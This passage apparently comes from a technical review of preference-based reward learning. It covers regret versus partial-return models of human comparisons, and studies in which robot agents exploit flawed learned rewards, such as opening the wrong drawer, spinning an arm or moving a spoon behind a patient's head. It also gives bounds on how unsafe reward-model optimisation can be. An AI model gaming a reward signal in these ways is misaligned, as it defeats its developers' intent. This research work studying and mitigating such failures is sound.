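Robometer had a clean record on the bowl task but not on a harder test. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer's success estimate as the reward. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but the share of runs in which the arm opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. Training on the true reward raised success by 13.9 points and barely changed how often the arm opened the wrong drawer.

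The results were similar on a real arm, with 120 trials for each kind of training. The original policy opened the wrong drawer in 8% of trials, the policies trained on Robometer in 24%, and those trained on the true reward in 10%.

Robometer gave successes a slightly higher average score than wrong-drawer runs, 0.64 compared with 0.61. The average across all runs was only 0.32 because most failures achieved very little. Luo and colleagues explain that training makes an outcome more common when it scores above the runs it can replace, even if another outcome scores higher. In a simple version of their model, training multiplies the frequency of each outcome by e to the power of twice its score, then rescales the total to 100%. Successes would rise from 17% to about 30% of runs, and wrong-drawer runs from 14% to about 23%.

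The wrong-instruction pairs were supposed to prevent such errors, but they may have been too easy. They contrast different tasks, and half of them combine videos from different collections, so the network can often distinguish the videos without identifying which of two similar objects the robot touched. In the unseen scenes, Robometer picked the right video in 98% of pairs with different tasks, but in only 83% of pairs with attempts of different quality. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples of the same action on another object in the same scene.

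The paper's own fix works in simulation. After each run, a program returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, renders the images again and has Robometer score the new images. The arm then gets no credit for opening the wrong drawer. With this change, the success rate rose by 14.1 points, while the rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by only 1.9.

Robometer can still be useful when a robot relies on it less. In another of Liang and colleagues' experiments, a model predicted six continuations at each decision, and Robometer picked the best. This raised success at putting an ice cream on the pink plate from 20% to 70% over 10 trials, mainly because the robot stopped choosing plates of the wrong colour. Picking the best of six gives a policy far fewer chances to exploit Robometer's errors than thousands of training steps do.

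### Robots trained on comparisons by people

Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, asked annotators to compare whole attempts by real robot arms. The annotators named the qualities that mattered and chose the better attempt on each, rather than choosing one overall. In a task with toast, one attempt might use the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. An overall choice between them would be close to arbitrary, but each is clearly better in one respect.

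The reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula but also takes the name of a quality as input, so it gives each attempt a separate score for each quality. The policy then learns by imitation from both good and bad attempts, with these scores as additional inputs. At test time, the researchers set the score inputs to high values.

On four real tasks, with 20 trials per method and task, this method's average success rate was 38 percentage points higher than that of the next best method. On a simulated task of rearranging objects, it succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 79% when using single overall preferences, a difference within the margin of error. Policies trained only on success and failure learned to put plates in the right place on a table but often dropped them.

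For the toast task, people compared 295 pairs of attempts and gave 1,477 judgments, using 41 descriptions. Their standards changed as the robots improved. For folding shorts, an annotator first noted whether each fold happened at all, and later looked for wrinkles and poor alignment. Robometer's automatic pairs contain no such judgments, but they cover many tasks, whereas Torne and colleagues collected new comparisons for each one.

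*Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) has a person take over when the robot goes wrong, and uses these interventions to teach the policy which actions to prefer and which to avoid. Unlike a comparison, an intervention shows the robot how to recover, but someone has to be watching when it goes wrong.

### Work left for people

Liang and colleagues call their training automatic because Robometer determines when a run has succeeded and when the next stage begins, but someone still had to put the bowl back in the rack after every run. A run on that task lasted at most 240 steps, so 10,000 steps required at least 41 resets, or about one a minute.

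People also had to prepare the training data. Operators often keep recording after a task is finished, so the researchers watched ten videos from each source and marked where the task ended, which took about two minutes per source.

As a robot made coffee, Robometer's progress estimate stalled or fell if the instruction was short, and rose steadily if the instruction spelled out the steps. Robometer also wasn't trained to recognise dangerous situations, and it can't sense forces, so it may not detect a weak grip until the object falls.

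Luo and colleagues' check for wrong-object errors also requires human judgment on a real robot. Before training, a person watches the original policy's attempts and labels each as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure. If Robometer scores the wrong-object failures above the runs they could replace, training will probably make those failures more common. The check used 120 to 512 attempts in their studies, compared with 5,040 in a single training run.

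## What people judge when they compare two clips

Robometer learns mostly from pairs that a program labels by fixed rules. When people make the comparisons, learning a reward model also requires an assumption about how they choose. Most methods since 2017 assume that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher partial return, the sum of the rewards inside it. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people instead judge the decisions in each clip and prefer the clip whose decisions are closer to the best available.

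### Two clips with the same return

Suppose a robot has to walk to a goal and receives a reward of −1 for each step. Two clips start five steps from the goal and last two steps. In clip A the robot walks towards the goal, and in clip B it walks away. Each clip has a partial return of −2, so the usual model, P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)) with R as the partial return, predicts that people will split evenly. Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers will prefer clip A.

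Their alternative uses segment regret. Let V(s) be the highest return the robot can still get from situation s if it makes no more mistakes. In a task without chance events, the regret of a clip is

regret = V(start) − (R + V(end)),

which is the return that the clip's decisions have thrown away. People should tend to prefer the clip with less of it:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(regret(B) − regret(A)).

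The best possible return from five steps away is −5. Clip A ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Clip B ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip A is σ(4), or about 0.98.

The two models can also predict opposite preferences. In one clip, a car races towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while in another, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Only the scrape has reduced the reward so far, so the first clip has the higher partial return, but the second has the lower regret.

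When outcomes depend on chance, Knox and colleagues measure each decision by its expected result. The regret of one step is V(s) − Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a and then acting as well as possible. By this measure, buying a lottery ticket is a mistake even in a clip where the ticket wins and the partial return is high.

The two models make identical predictions when both clips start in the same situation, run to the end of the task, and involve no chance events. Their disagreement therefore matters most for clips cut from the middle of a run, as in the 2017 method.

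### What unlimited comparisons leave open

Knox and colleagues also asked which kind of judge would be more informative, assuming the judge follows one of the models exactly and can compare every pair of clips of a given length without limit. They proved that in three contexts, comparisons by partial return can fail to determine the best policy.

Labels from a judge of partial return can fail to show which action is best, even if the judge never makes errors. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble that wins 11 half the time and loses 10 otherwise. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the prize were 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5 and the agent should play safe. The judge ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so the labels are identical. A judge of segment regret prefers both gambling clips, including the losing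 one, to the safe clip when the prize is 11, and prefers the safe clip when the prize is 9.

The problem can also arise without chance. Suppose quitting carries a penalty of 10 and finishing takes two steps. Finishing is better if each step carries a penalty of 4, but quitting is better if each carries a penalty of 6. A perfect judge of single steps prefers an ordinary step to quitting in both cases, so the judge's answers don't show whether finishing or quitting is better. Skalse and colleagues proved that the sizes of these penalties could be recovered from judges' comparisons if the judges erred in exactly the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

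The second context is a task that can vary in length, and here random errors don't help. In the walking task, adding 2 to the reward at every step changes it from −1 to 1. The total rewards for clips A and B both rise from −2 to 2, and the predicted choices between clips of equal length stay the same, as they do when any constant is added. But a robot that reaches the goal in five steps now gets a total reward of 5, while one that wanders for 1,000 steps gets 1,000, so the best policy is never to finish.

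Segment regret avoids this problem. Once steps earn reward, heading for the goal is a mistake, so the regret model would no longer predict that people prefer clip A. If people do prefer it, their labels rule out the shifted reward.

Partial return can distinguish the two rewards if some clips end early. Suppose one clip reaches the goal after one step and receives no further reward, while another walks for two steps. Their partial returns are −1 and −2 under the true reward, but 1 and 2 after the shift, so the preference reverses.

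The third context is a comparison of single steps when the discount factor, which shrinks delayed rewards, is unknown. An agent might have to choose between 1 point now and 2 points in ten steps. At a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward is worth 0.70, so the agent should take the 1 point. At 0.99, the later reward is worth 1.81, so the agent should wait. The partial return of a single step contains no delayed reward, so it can't be used to infer which factor applies.

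If people judge clips by segment regret, unlimited comparisons are enough to identify the set of optimal policies in all three contexts. Regret is never negative, and a clip has zero regret only if every decision in it was the best available. The optimal clips are therefore the ones that no other clip beats, and their actions show what an optimal policy does in each situation. This proof gives developers a reason to want people to judge by regret, but it doesn't show that people do.

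### Fifty people and a delivery van

Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to compare clips of a delivery van moving on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination added 50 points, and hitting a sheep subtracted 50. Each ordinary move subtracted 1 point, and each move on brick subtracted 2. Some cells held a coin that added 1 point or a roadblock that subtracted 1.

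Participants learned these values, expressed in dollars, and drove the van themselves. Each then judged 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The researchers dropped people who scored poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They designed the task so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was usually hard to work out. This made it a fairly demanding test for the regret model, which assumes that people recognise the best decisions.

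The regret model predicted people's choices better than the partial return model, but neither predicted individual choices well. The average cross-entropy loss on held-out preferences was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.57, 0.54 and 0.50 for the choice a person made.

Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to favour the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more, which the sum of rewards alone cannot explain.

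Better prediction also led to better policies when labels were scarce. The researchers split the preferences into groups, used each model to fit a reward function to each group, and computed the best policy for each reward function. With groups of about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often. With about 180 or more, both models always produced near-optimal policies, although the regret model's were usually slightly better.

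Partial return did this well only with a second batch of comparisons, which the researchers had collected solely to improve its results. Without that batch, its policies did worse than random driving. The regret method had a different advantage, since its reward function had only a few weights and it estimated V from a set of policies computed in advance. That works on a small grid but is hard to extend to a robot with a camera.

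### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Methods based on partial return have trained many good agents, which is surprising if people judge by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains this by examining what such a method learns from regret-based choices.

Both preference models add up a number for each step and compare the totals. In the partial return model the number is the reward. In the regret model it is the optimal advantage,

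A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

which is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. The fitting procedure is the same in both cases. If people choose by regret, a network that developers call a reward model will approximate the advantage function.

In the walking task, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2, because the robot wastes that step and needs another to get back. An agent trained with these advantages as rewards still learns to walk to the goal. The best action scores 0 in every situation, so the best possible return is also 0. The agent achieves that only by always choosing the best action.

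Mistaking the advantage for the reward can even speed up learning. The true reward is −1 for every step, so the agent has to discover which direction leads to a better outcome later, whereas the advantage already reflects each step's later consequences. On 100 simulated grids, a standard learning algorithm needed less practice with the learned advantage than with the true reward. This may also help explain the good 2017 result with human labels in Enduro.

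Errors in the learned numbers can make the best action in each situation score slightly above 0 instead of exactly 0. The agent may then find a loop, a series of actions that brings it back to where it started with a positive total, and collect reward forever by repeating it. Pacing in front of a door, the earlier example of a reward pit, is a loop of this kind. If the errors instead give every loop a negative total, the agent tries to end the task, even when it should keep going.

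Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on small grids, with synthetic labels based on regret. Some agents treated the learned function as a reward, and others took the action with the highest learned advantage. The two kinds of agent performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the total reward of the best loop correctly predicted which kind would do better.

A partial remedy is to let clips continue past the end of a task, with a reward of 0 for every later step. This gives the scale a known zero, and in the experiments it moved the best action's score closer to 0 in most situations. Some bias remained, so Knox and colleagues warn developers against relying on partial return.

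The paper also reinterprets chatbot training. Developers usually treat each reply as if the conversation ended there, which amounts to a discount factor of 0, even though a reply affects what the user says next. If people's choices between replies reflect regret, the learned score is an advantage that already accounts for later turns. Picking the reply with the highest score is then correct for the whole conversation, with no change to the code. This interpretation depends on people considering later turns when they compare replies, which the paper did not test.

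### Teaching people to fit the formula

Instead of looking for a formula that fits people, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's choices fit the formula. They used the delivery task again and tried three interventions:

- showing each clip's partial return or regret on the screen
- training people to calculate one of these quantities and choose by it
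- changing the question from "Which path do you prefer?"

The new question was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. The first question resembles the 2017 instruction to judge only what happens in the clip.

The table gives the share of choices that matched an error-free version of the researchers' target model. The last two rows come from a follow-up in which people trained on the delivery task and then judged a spaceship task with different rewards.

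| Intervention | Target | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Numbers on screen | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| New question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| New question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
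| Training, then a new task | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |

In all four control groups, regret matched people's choices better than partial return did. This supports the 2022 finding with new participants, although the tasks were still small grids whose rewards people had learned beforehand.

Showing people the numbers had a large effect for both targets, but it requires a known reward function, and a developer who has one does not need comparisons. Training people is more practical, and it raised agreement by about 22 percentage points for partial return and 7 for regret. The new question moved people about 10 points towards partial return and had no significant effect for regret.

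In the follow-up, training in partial return carried over to the new task, but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because regret requires people to work out the best possible continuation of each clip. People trained in regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 on average, compared with 1.2 for those trained in partial return, on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult). They also felt less able to calculate the quantity they had been taught. Yet they agreed more with the rule they had learned, at 6.6 out of 7 compared with 4.8. The researchers suggest teaching regret as an intuition instead of a calculation.

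Another follow-up added tunnels that moved the van to a random place. Changing the question did not bring people's answers significantly closer to either of the two models the changes targeted.

In the main training experiment, people who had learned to judge by partial return followed that model closely, but the reward functions fitted to their choices often produced poor policies. The clips came from random driving and included few pairs in which one clip ended early at the destination, so the labels did not determine the reward's zero point. Adding 50 synthetic comparisons of that kind improved the results considerably.

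The groups in the training and question experiments had only nine or ten people each. The researchers excluded 19 of 49 people from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the question experiment for failing checks on comprehension and attention. The percentages therefore describe people who understood the task well. Contractors who misread a game may respond differently to a new question.

### Learning a policy without a reward model

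The regret method of 2022 was hard to use on large tasks because it had to re-estimate V whenever the reward function changed. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) removed this step by training the policy directly on the comparisons.

They used a version of reinforcement learning that also rewards an agent for keeping its actions varied. In this version, the optimal advantage of an action is proportional to the logarithm of the probability that the best policy gives it:

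A(s, a) = α log π(a | s).

The constant α sets how much weight variety gets. Substituting this expression into the regret model gives a formula that contains only the policy, so training can adjust the policy until it predicts people's choices.

Suppose α is 1 and later steps are not discounted. The current policy gives the two actions in clip A probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.20. It gives the two actions in clip B probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, which multiply to 0.02. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.02), or about 0.91. If the person picks B, training makes B's actions more likely and A's less likely.

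This also removes the constant offset, because the probabilities in each situation have to add up to 1, which prevents adding the same amount to every action's score. Hejna and colleagues prove that the method finds the optimal policy if it has unlimited regret-based comparisons. With limited data, many policies fit the labels equally well, including some that favour actions nobody has compared. The researchers therefore gave less weight to the rejected clip in each pair, which favours policies that stay close to the recorded actions.

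They tested the method on six Meta-World tasks, using recordings of robot arms that succeeded about half the time. With direct readings of the arm's state, it did better on five of the six tasks than a method that first fits a reward model. With camera images and few comparisons per clip, the two did about equally well. The new method trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and needed less than a quarter as many network parameters.

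The labels in these tests were synthetic and followed the regret model, so the tests could not show whether real people's preferences follow it too. Hejna and colleagues ran a smaller test with 100 or 500 human preferences on each of four sets of simulated walking and hopping. Their method scored 109 against 89 for the reward-model method on one hopping set, but 48 against 72 on one walking set. They suggest that the single person who labelled the walking clips followed rules planned in advance, which may not match regret.

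*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on this work, using contrastive preference learning to train safe policies from recorded behaviour. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) describes partial return and regret as the two mainstream models of human preference.

The choice of model also matters for experiments with synthetic labels. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids labelling short clips by partial return because such labels do not match human judgments. Many experiments in earlier sections used partial-return labels, so their results show how well a method learns from a judge who adds up rewards, which may differ from how well it learns from people.

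### What judges believe about the agent

The regret model assumes that people compare an agent with a perfect one. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) argues that people instead consider what they think this particular agent can do. In its example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. A clumsy driver should take the inland road, even though a perfect driver should take the cliff road.

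Suppose the cliff road is worth 10 points, the inland road 6, and a crash −100. A driver who never crashes gains 4 points by choosing the cliff road. For a driver who crashes on 5% of trips on the cliff road, it is worth an average of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 points, so the inland road is better. If a judge assumes perfect driving and prefers the cliff clip, training may lead a car that crashes this often to take the cliff road.

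Dandekar and colleagues keep the regret formula but replace the perfect policy with the one the judge expects the agent to follow after training. In their human study, giving participants different impressions of an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. In simulations, labels from a judge who assumed perfect behaviour often led to worse policies than labels from a judge with a realistic view of the agent. Assuming perfect behaviour is right only if the agent can learn any policy and has unlimited error-free labels.

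*SP3O* (2026) takes a middle position for similar reasons. Its preference model scores a clip by its rewards and the value of the state it ends in, so it can distinguish walking towards a goal from walking away. The judge needs some idea of what happens after the clip, but less knowledge of the task than the regret model requires.

### Regret in language models

Like contrastive preference learning, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which is used to train chatbots, learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is the special case of contrastive preference learning in which each clip is a single reply to the same prompt. This case excludes judgments of unfinished work, such as half a solution to a maths problem.

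*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) argues that people judge an unfinished argument by where they expect it to lead and by what the writer could have done instead. A reader who sees where a correct first step is going will prefer it to a step towards a dead end, even if the correct step has produced no result yet.

DPO scores a step by how much more likely the trained model is to generate it than the original model was. Kim and colleagues add a term that compares the trained model's probabilities for the rest of the answer with those of the model that generated the answer. An early step then gets a worse score if the trained model is unlikely to generate the steps that followed it.

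The experiments used two small Qwen3 models, trained on about 16,000 comparisons of general replies. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which another language model compares replies with those of a reference model, the larger model's length-corrected win rate was 55% after training with the new method and 33% after DPO. The new method also beat DPO on most of the mathematics tests, for which the models learned from a separate set of comparisons between correct and incorrect solutions. Against KTO, a method that needs only a good or bad label for each reply, the new method scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 (55% to 52%) but lower on another test, Arena-Hard (60% to 64%).

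The researchers also cut the last 16 to 80 tokens (pieces of words) from correct solutions and labelled the cut versions as worse. Adding 30,000 of these pairs raised DPO's accuracy on grade-school maths from 72.6% to 77.7% with the smaller model. The new method's accuracy was about 80% with or without them, which suggests that its formula already favours finished solutions.

None of these experiments tested how people judge text. The comparisons came from model-written replies and checks of mathematical answers, and the claim about human judgment relies on earlier work in psychology. The gains over DPO could therefore come from a better training signal, even if people do not compare replies by regret.

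## Accurate reward models that train bad agents

Training on a reward model can produce a bad agent even when every preference label is correct. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on error-free synthetic labels. The models predicted 93% to 98% of new comparisons correctly, but agents trained on them still did badly and, in one task, almost never succeeded.

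### Three simulated robots

In Reacher, a two-part arm has to bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. For each task, Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on the true reward, then replaced a varying share of its actions, from none to all, with random ones. This produced 324 runs per task, ranging from excellent to very poor. A program compared every pair of runs by true return, making 324 × 323 / 2 = 52,326 comparisons per task.

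The researchers trained the reward model on these comparisons, then froze it and used it to train a new agent for a million steps. They measured the reward model's accuracy on 1,770 comparisons between 60 further runs of the same kind.

| Task | Test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward | Learned score of the agent trained on it | Learned score of the agent trained on the true reward |
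|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 97% | 10% | 83% | 45 | 3 |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% | 277 | 124 |
| Itch Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% | 17 | 10 |

The last two columns show that the agents failed because the reward model scored bad behaviour above good, not because the learning algorithm did a poor job of maximising a sound reward. In all three tasks, the failing agents had higher learned scores than the agents that could do the task. If the algorithm had been at fault, their scores would have been lower.

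Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% in Feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in Reacher and from 0% to 1% in Itch Scratching.

### Behind the patient's head

The feeding robot's reward model received the spoon's position relative to the mouth as a signed number. Suppose this number is in centimetres, negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it, inside or beyond the head. Nearly all the recorded runs approached from the front, so two simple rewards explain the comparisons equally well. One is minus the distance to the mouth, and the other is the signed position itself. In front of the mouth they are identical, so a spoon at −30 gets −30 from both. Behind the mouth they differ, and a spoon at +20 gets −20 from the first and +20 from the second.

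The reward model learned something close to the second, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The test comparisons could not reveal the error because they came from the same kind of runs and had the same gap.

In Reacher, high joint speeds happened to coincide with slightly higher rewards in the data, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. This hardly affected its predictions, because the arm rarely moved very fast in the recorded runs. But at extreme speeds even a small weight produces a large reward, so the agent folded its arm and spun. The model had correctly ranked runs with a folded arm below runs that reached the target, but it had no comparisons that involved spinning at such speeds.

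Tien and colleagues call a feature like joint speed spurious, meaning that it correlates with the reward in the training data but doesn't contribute to it. An error about such a feature is harmless on the training distribution but becomes serious when the distribution shifts, and the agent causes that shift by learning to do whatever the reward model scores too highly.

HalfCheetah, the two-legged running robot, was an exception. With 7,140 comparisons or more, its reward model no longer gave bad running clearly higher rewards than good running. The true reward in HalfCheetah depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the model received as an input. Many of the walking and running tasks in earlier sections have similarly simple rewards, which may be partly why reward learning worked so well on them.

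### Extra inputs, larger networks, noise and hidden information

Removing spurious features from the reward model's input worked in Reacher, where agents performed better the fewer irrelevant inputs the model had. It didn't work in Feeding, because the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the reward model needs.

Larger networks did not reliably help either. To see why, Tien and colleagues used EPIC, a measure of the distance between two reward functions that ignores differences, such as scale, that can't change the best policy. The distance depends on the situations over which it is computed. A larger network was slightly closer to the true reward than a smaller one over the runs used to train the reward model (0.21 compared with 0.23), but further from it over the situations that agents visited in training (0.71 compared with 0.60).

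The researchers then replaced the perfect judge with four imperfect ones. The first chose randomly, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, which made about 3% of its labels wrong. The second gave less weight to the early part of each run, the third skipped pairs in which both runs were poor, and the fourth gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Agents trained on these judges' labels did much worse, although test accuracy remained high, and with the Bradley-Terry and skipping judges it was at least as high as with the perfect judge. Skalse and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry noise helps to identify a reward when comparisons are unlimited, but with 52,326 comparisons from a narrow range of runs, it seems to have done only harm.

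Hidden information did the most damage. In one version of Feeding, neither the reward model nor the agent had information about where the food was, and success fell from 97% to 4%. (The 97% is higher than in the main experiment, probably because this reward model was a larger network.) The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. Yet an agent with the same limited view succeeded in 99% of runs when it trained on the true reward, so it could carry food without observing it as long as the reward took the food into account.

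Reward learning failed on the Itch Scratching task even with no irrelevant inputs, noise or hidden information, and with more data and larger networks. The true reward requires the robot to make contact near the itch, at some distance from its last contact, and without too much force. Adding an input that directly indicated whether the robot had just scratched sharply improved performance. The original inputs already contained all the information, but the network had not combined them correctly.

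### Better agents, worse reward models

In 2018, some new Atari agents performed badly after training on frozen reward models from good agents. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) focused on this problem in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They distinguish the sampler, which trains alongside the reward model and supplies the clips, from the relearner, a new agent that trains from scratch on the finished model.

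In HalfCheetah, the researchers gave every reward model 2,000 synthetic comparisons and varied only how much the sampler trained between rounds of labelling, from 1 million steps in total to 8 million. Samplers that trained more ran better, but the resulting reward models produced worse relearners. For each amount of sampler training, they trained ten reward models and five relearners on each model, so a few unlucky runs probably don't explain the result.

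McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model saw too few clips of a robot getting from flailing to running. A sampler that trains for a long time soon runs well, so most of its clips show good running. A relearner starts by flailing, and the model has had little chance to learn which kinds of flailing are better than others. In a small grid world, extra training for the sampler had no such effect, so the result may depend on how gradually a task is learned.

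Most studies in this field judge a method by how well its sampler performs. That is reasonable if the user wants only that agent and will discard the reward model, but it is a poor test for anyone who plans to reuse the reward model with a stronger algorithm or a different robot, as developers of general reward models for robots do.

A second experiment used a 20-by-20 grid divided by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent's goal was to stay in the inner half. Samplers spent most of their time there, so the reward model had little training data from the outer half and sometimes gave cells in it very high scores by accident. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, and some earned almost no reward. When the reward was the average of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler.

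Averaging works here because the networks make different mistakes where they have no data. Suppose the best cell in the inner half is worth 10, and one network scores an unvisited outer cell at 15 while the other four score it at 2. The average is 4.6, so the agent stays in the inner half. Averaging would not have helped if all five networks had made the same mistake.

### How accurate a reward model would have to be

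These experiments do not settle whether a sufficiently accurate reward model is always safe to optimise. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that it is, but that the accuracy required is usually far higher than can be achieved.

Their theory concerns the data distribution D, which gives the probability that each situation-action pair appears in the reward model's training data. The model's error is its average distance from the true reward under D, divided by the difference between the highest and lowest true reward for one step. Policy regret runs from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst. A data distribution is safe for an error level ε and a regret limit L if any policy that is optimal for a reward model with an error of at most ε has a regret below L.

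If every pair has some chance of appearing in the data, a small enough ε always makes the distribution safe. Fluri and colleagues prove that this is enough:

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of returns / range of rewards) × (probability of the rarest pair) × L.

Here γ is the discount factor, the range of returns is the difference between the best and worst policies' expected returns, and the range of rewards is the difference between the highest and lowest single-step rewards.

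Take a discount factor of 0.9, a regret limit of 0.1 and a task in which the rarest pair makes up one in a million of the data. The range of returns can be at most 10 times the range of rewards, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … adds up to 10. With this most favourable value, the permitted error is

(0.1 / 1.414) × 10 × 0.000001 × 0.1 ≈ 0.00000007,

or about 7 in 100 million. The proof isn't being needlessly strict, since Fluri and colleagues also show that the bound is tight up to a factor of √2.

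The rarest state-action pair determines the result because a low average error can hide a large error on that pair. If a pair has a probability of one in a million and the model is wrong only there, an average error of 7 in 100 million means it misjudges that pair by 7% of the reward range. With an average error of one in a million, it would misjudge the pair by the full range, and an optimal agent might spend all its time there. Real tasks have so many states and actions that some pairs are far rarer than one in a million.

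Developers can't choose an error level this low. They train until the error stops falling, perhaps at 1%. Fluri and colleagues prove that a data distribution is then unsafe if some bad policy's situations and actions together make up less than 1% of the data. This is because a reward model could give the highest possible reward to everything that policy does and be right everywhere else. Its average error would be below 1%, and the bad policy would be optimal for it.

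In some tasks, no choice of training data can help. Suppose a task has 100 bad policies, no two of which ever take the same action in the same situation. Their shares of the data add up to at most 100%, so at least one of them gets 1% or less, however the developer collects the data. Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper gives chatbots as an example. A harmful answer can be written in many styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space, and training data can't contain enough examples of each.

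### Penalties for leaving familiar behaviour

Developers often add a penalty that grows as the trained policy departs from a reference policy, such as an imitation policy or the original chatbot. The penalty is usually the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. This should keep the agent close to the kind of behaviour the reward model was trained on.

Fluri and colleagues prove that a penalty of any fixed strength still leaves many data distributions unsafe. A task with a single decision shows why this holds for the KL penalty. The best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each action by e^(score/penalty weight), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the weight is 0.1, the reference policy chooses a bad action once in a million times, and the reward model scores that action 2 points above all the others. The new policy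 multiplies the action's odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million, so it chooses the action 99.8% of the time. If the action is really 1 point worse than the others, the reward model overrates it by 3 points, but this adds only 0.000003 points to the reward model's average error.

Making the bad action rarer in the reference policy doesn't solve the problem. If the action were a thousand times rarer, the reward model would have to score it only about 0.7 points higher to produce the same result, and the action's contribution to the average error would fall almost a thousandfold.

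Tien and colleagues tried such a penalty. They trained a second network to distinguish the reward model's training data from the agent's behaviour, used it to estimate the KL divergence between the two, and subtracted this estimate from the reward at strengths from 0.01 to 10. No strength helped, and performance got even worse. They conclude that the agent exploited the second network's errors as well. In the Playhouse, by contrast, continued imitation of human players may have kept agents from exploiting the reward model.

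### From the worst case to practice

In this theory, a distribution counts as unsafe if a single bad reward model fits the data, even if no training method would ever produce that model. The results therefore don't give the probability of failure. Fluri and colleagues note that neural networks often do much better than the worst case, and call their results weak evidence that current methods aren't mature enough for high-stakes use. The theory does show that a low average error can't by itself guarantee a good agent. A guarantee requires another reason to trust the reward model, such as knowledge of how networks behave outside their data or of where the agent will go.

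The experiments with simulated robots show that ordinary training does sometimes produce harmful reward models. Those experiments used synthetic labels, but *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) reports an equally stark case with human labels. A simulated arm had to open a drawer, starting from an imitation policy that succeeded in 10 of 10 runs. At each step, a planner generated 256 random variations on what this policy would do over the next 20 steps, scored them with a reward model and combined them into one action, giving more weight to those that scored higher.

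One author compared 300 pairs of clips for the reward model, without seeing the true returns. The model predicted 97% of held-out comparisons correctly. The drawer opened in all 20 runs when the planner gave moderate extra weight to high-scoring plans, but in none of 20 when it put nearly all the weight on the best-scoring ones. In one recorded run, the arm pulled at the air about 10 cm short of the handle. When the planner used the true reward with the same heavy weighting, the drawer opened every time.

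The main cause was the 55 pairs that the author marked "can't tell", not mistaken labels. The author agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the other pairs. The drawer opened in 6 of 10 runs when a program ranked all 300 pairs by true return, but never when it ranked only the pairs the author had decided. A planner chooses between plans that differ only slightly, so it depends on the correct order of the pairs that people find hardest to tell apart.

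### Fresh comparisons and wider coverage

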